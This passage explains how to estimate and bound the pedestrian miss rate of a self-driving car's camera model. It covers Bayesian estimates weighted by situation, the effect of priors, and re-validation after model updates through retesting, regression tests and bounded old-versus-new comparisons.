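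When the situation is uncertain, the car divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probability. If there is an 80% chance that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. The overall rate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the method's estimates came close to the true rates after 5,000 trials. On real driving images, the method gave the same overall detection rate for people as a simple count, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because it accounts for situations with very little data.

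The example camera's target is so strict that a starting assumption of 50% can put its expected miss rate over the limit even if it misses no one. The assumption has the same effect as adding one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to each situation. After 29,956 encounters without a miss in a single situation, the expected miss rate is one in 29,958. If the same encounters are spread evenly over eight situations, the eight imaginary misses raise it to about one in 3,700, which is over the limit. Developers could start from a lower miss rate, but they would have to justify it, like the prior in any other Bayesian test.

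Herd and colleagues also point out that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. The estimate leaves out situations that nobody has defined.

### After a model update

CUBICS gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence, which is dangerous when the model changes. Suppose the example camera has a record of 30,000 encounters without a miss, and an update then makes it miss one person in 1,000. After 3,000 more encounters and three misses, the combined record gives an expected miss rate of about one in 8,300. Restarting the record at the update would give one in 750, which is much closer to the true rate.

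Developers don't have to throw everything away, though:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hardware failure rates and braking distances | Still valid if the hardware and the vehicle are the same |
| How often each situation occurs | Still valid in the same operating domain |
| Recorded encounters with checked labels | Reusable if they played no part in the retraining |
| The old model's count of misses | Evidence about the old model only |
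| Proofs about the old model's parameters | Need repeating |

A full retest is the most convincing option, but a manufacturer that updates its model every month could not finish six months of driving before the next update. Replaying recorded encounters takes hours, but the recordings become less useful as a test each time they are reused. A camera with a different lens or image chip would also need new recordings.

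Regression testing is cheaper: developers run every new version on a collection of past failures and important cases. This is a good way to check that an old problem, such as failing to detect people behind low umbrellas, has not come back. It can't establish a miss rate, because developers chose the cases for their difficulty, and it won't reveal a new blind spot outside the collection.

A bounded claim lies between the two. Instead of measuring the new model's miss rate from the beginning, developers limit how much worse it could be than the old one:

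P(new model misses) ≤ P(old model misses) + P(new model misses someone the old model detected)

The last term is fairly easy to measure. The manufacturer can run both models on the same images from its fleet, and people need to check only the cases where the old model reported a person and the new one didn't.

Suppose the old camera passed a longer test that showed a miss rate of at most one in 20,000, or 50 in a million. In a further million encounters where the old model detected a person, the new model misses the person in 20. With 95% confidence, the rate at which the new model misses people the old one detected is below about 29 in a million. Adding the two bounds gives a miss rate for the new model of at most 79 in a million, with at least 90% confidence overall, which is within the limit of 100 in a million.

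This kind of comparison could also justify 99% confidence that the new version is no worse, which the conservative Bayesian method needs. Developers would have to count the people whom only the new model detects, as well as those it misses but the old one detected. That is harder to do fairly, because they would also have to check that the new detections are real.

If developers count only the losses, a second update with the same result would raise the upper limit to 108 in a million. That would use up the allowance, so the camera would need a full retest even if both updates had improved it.
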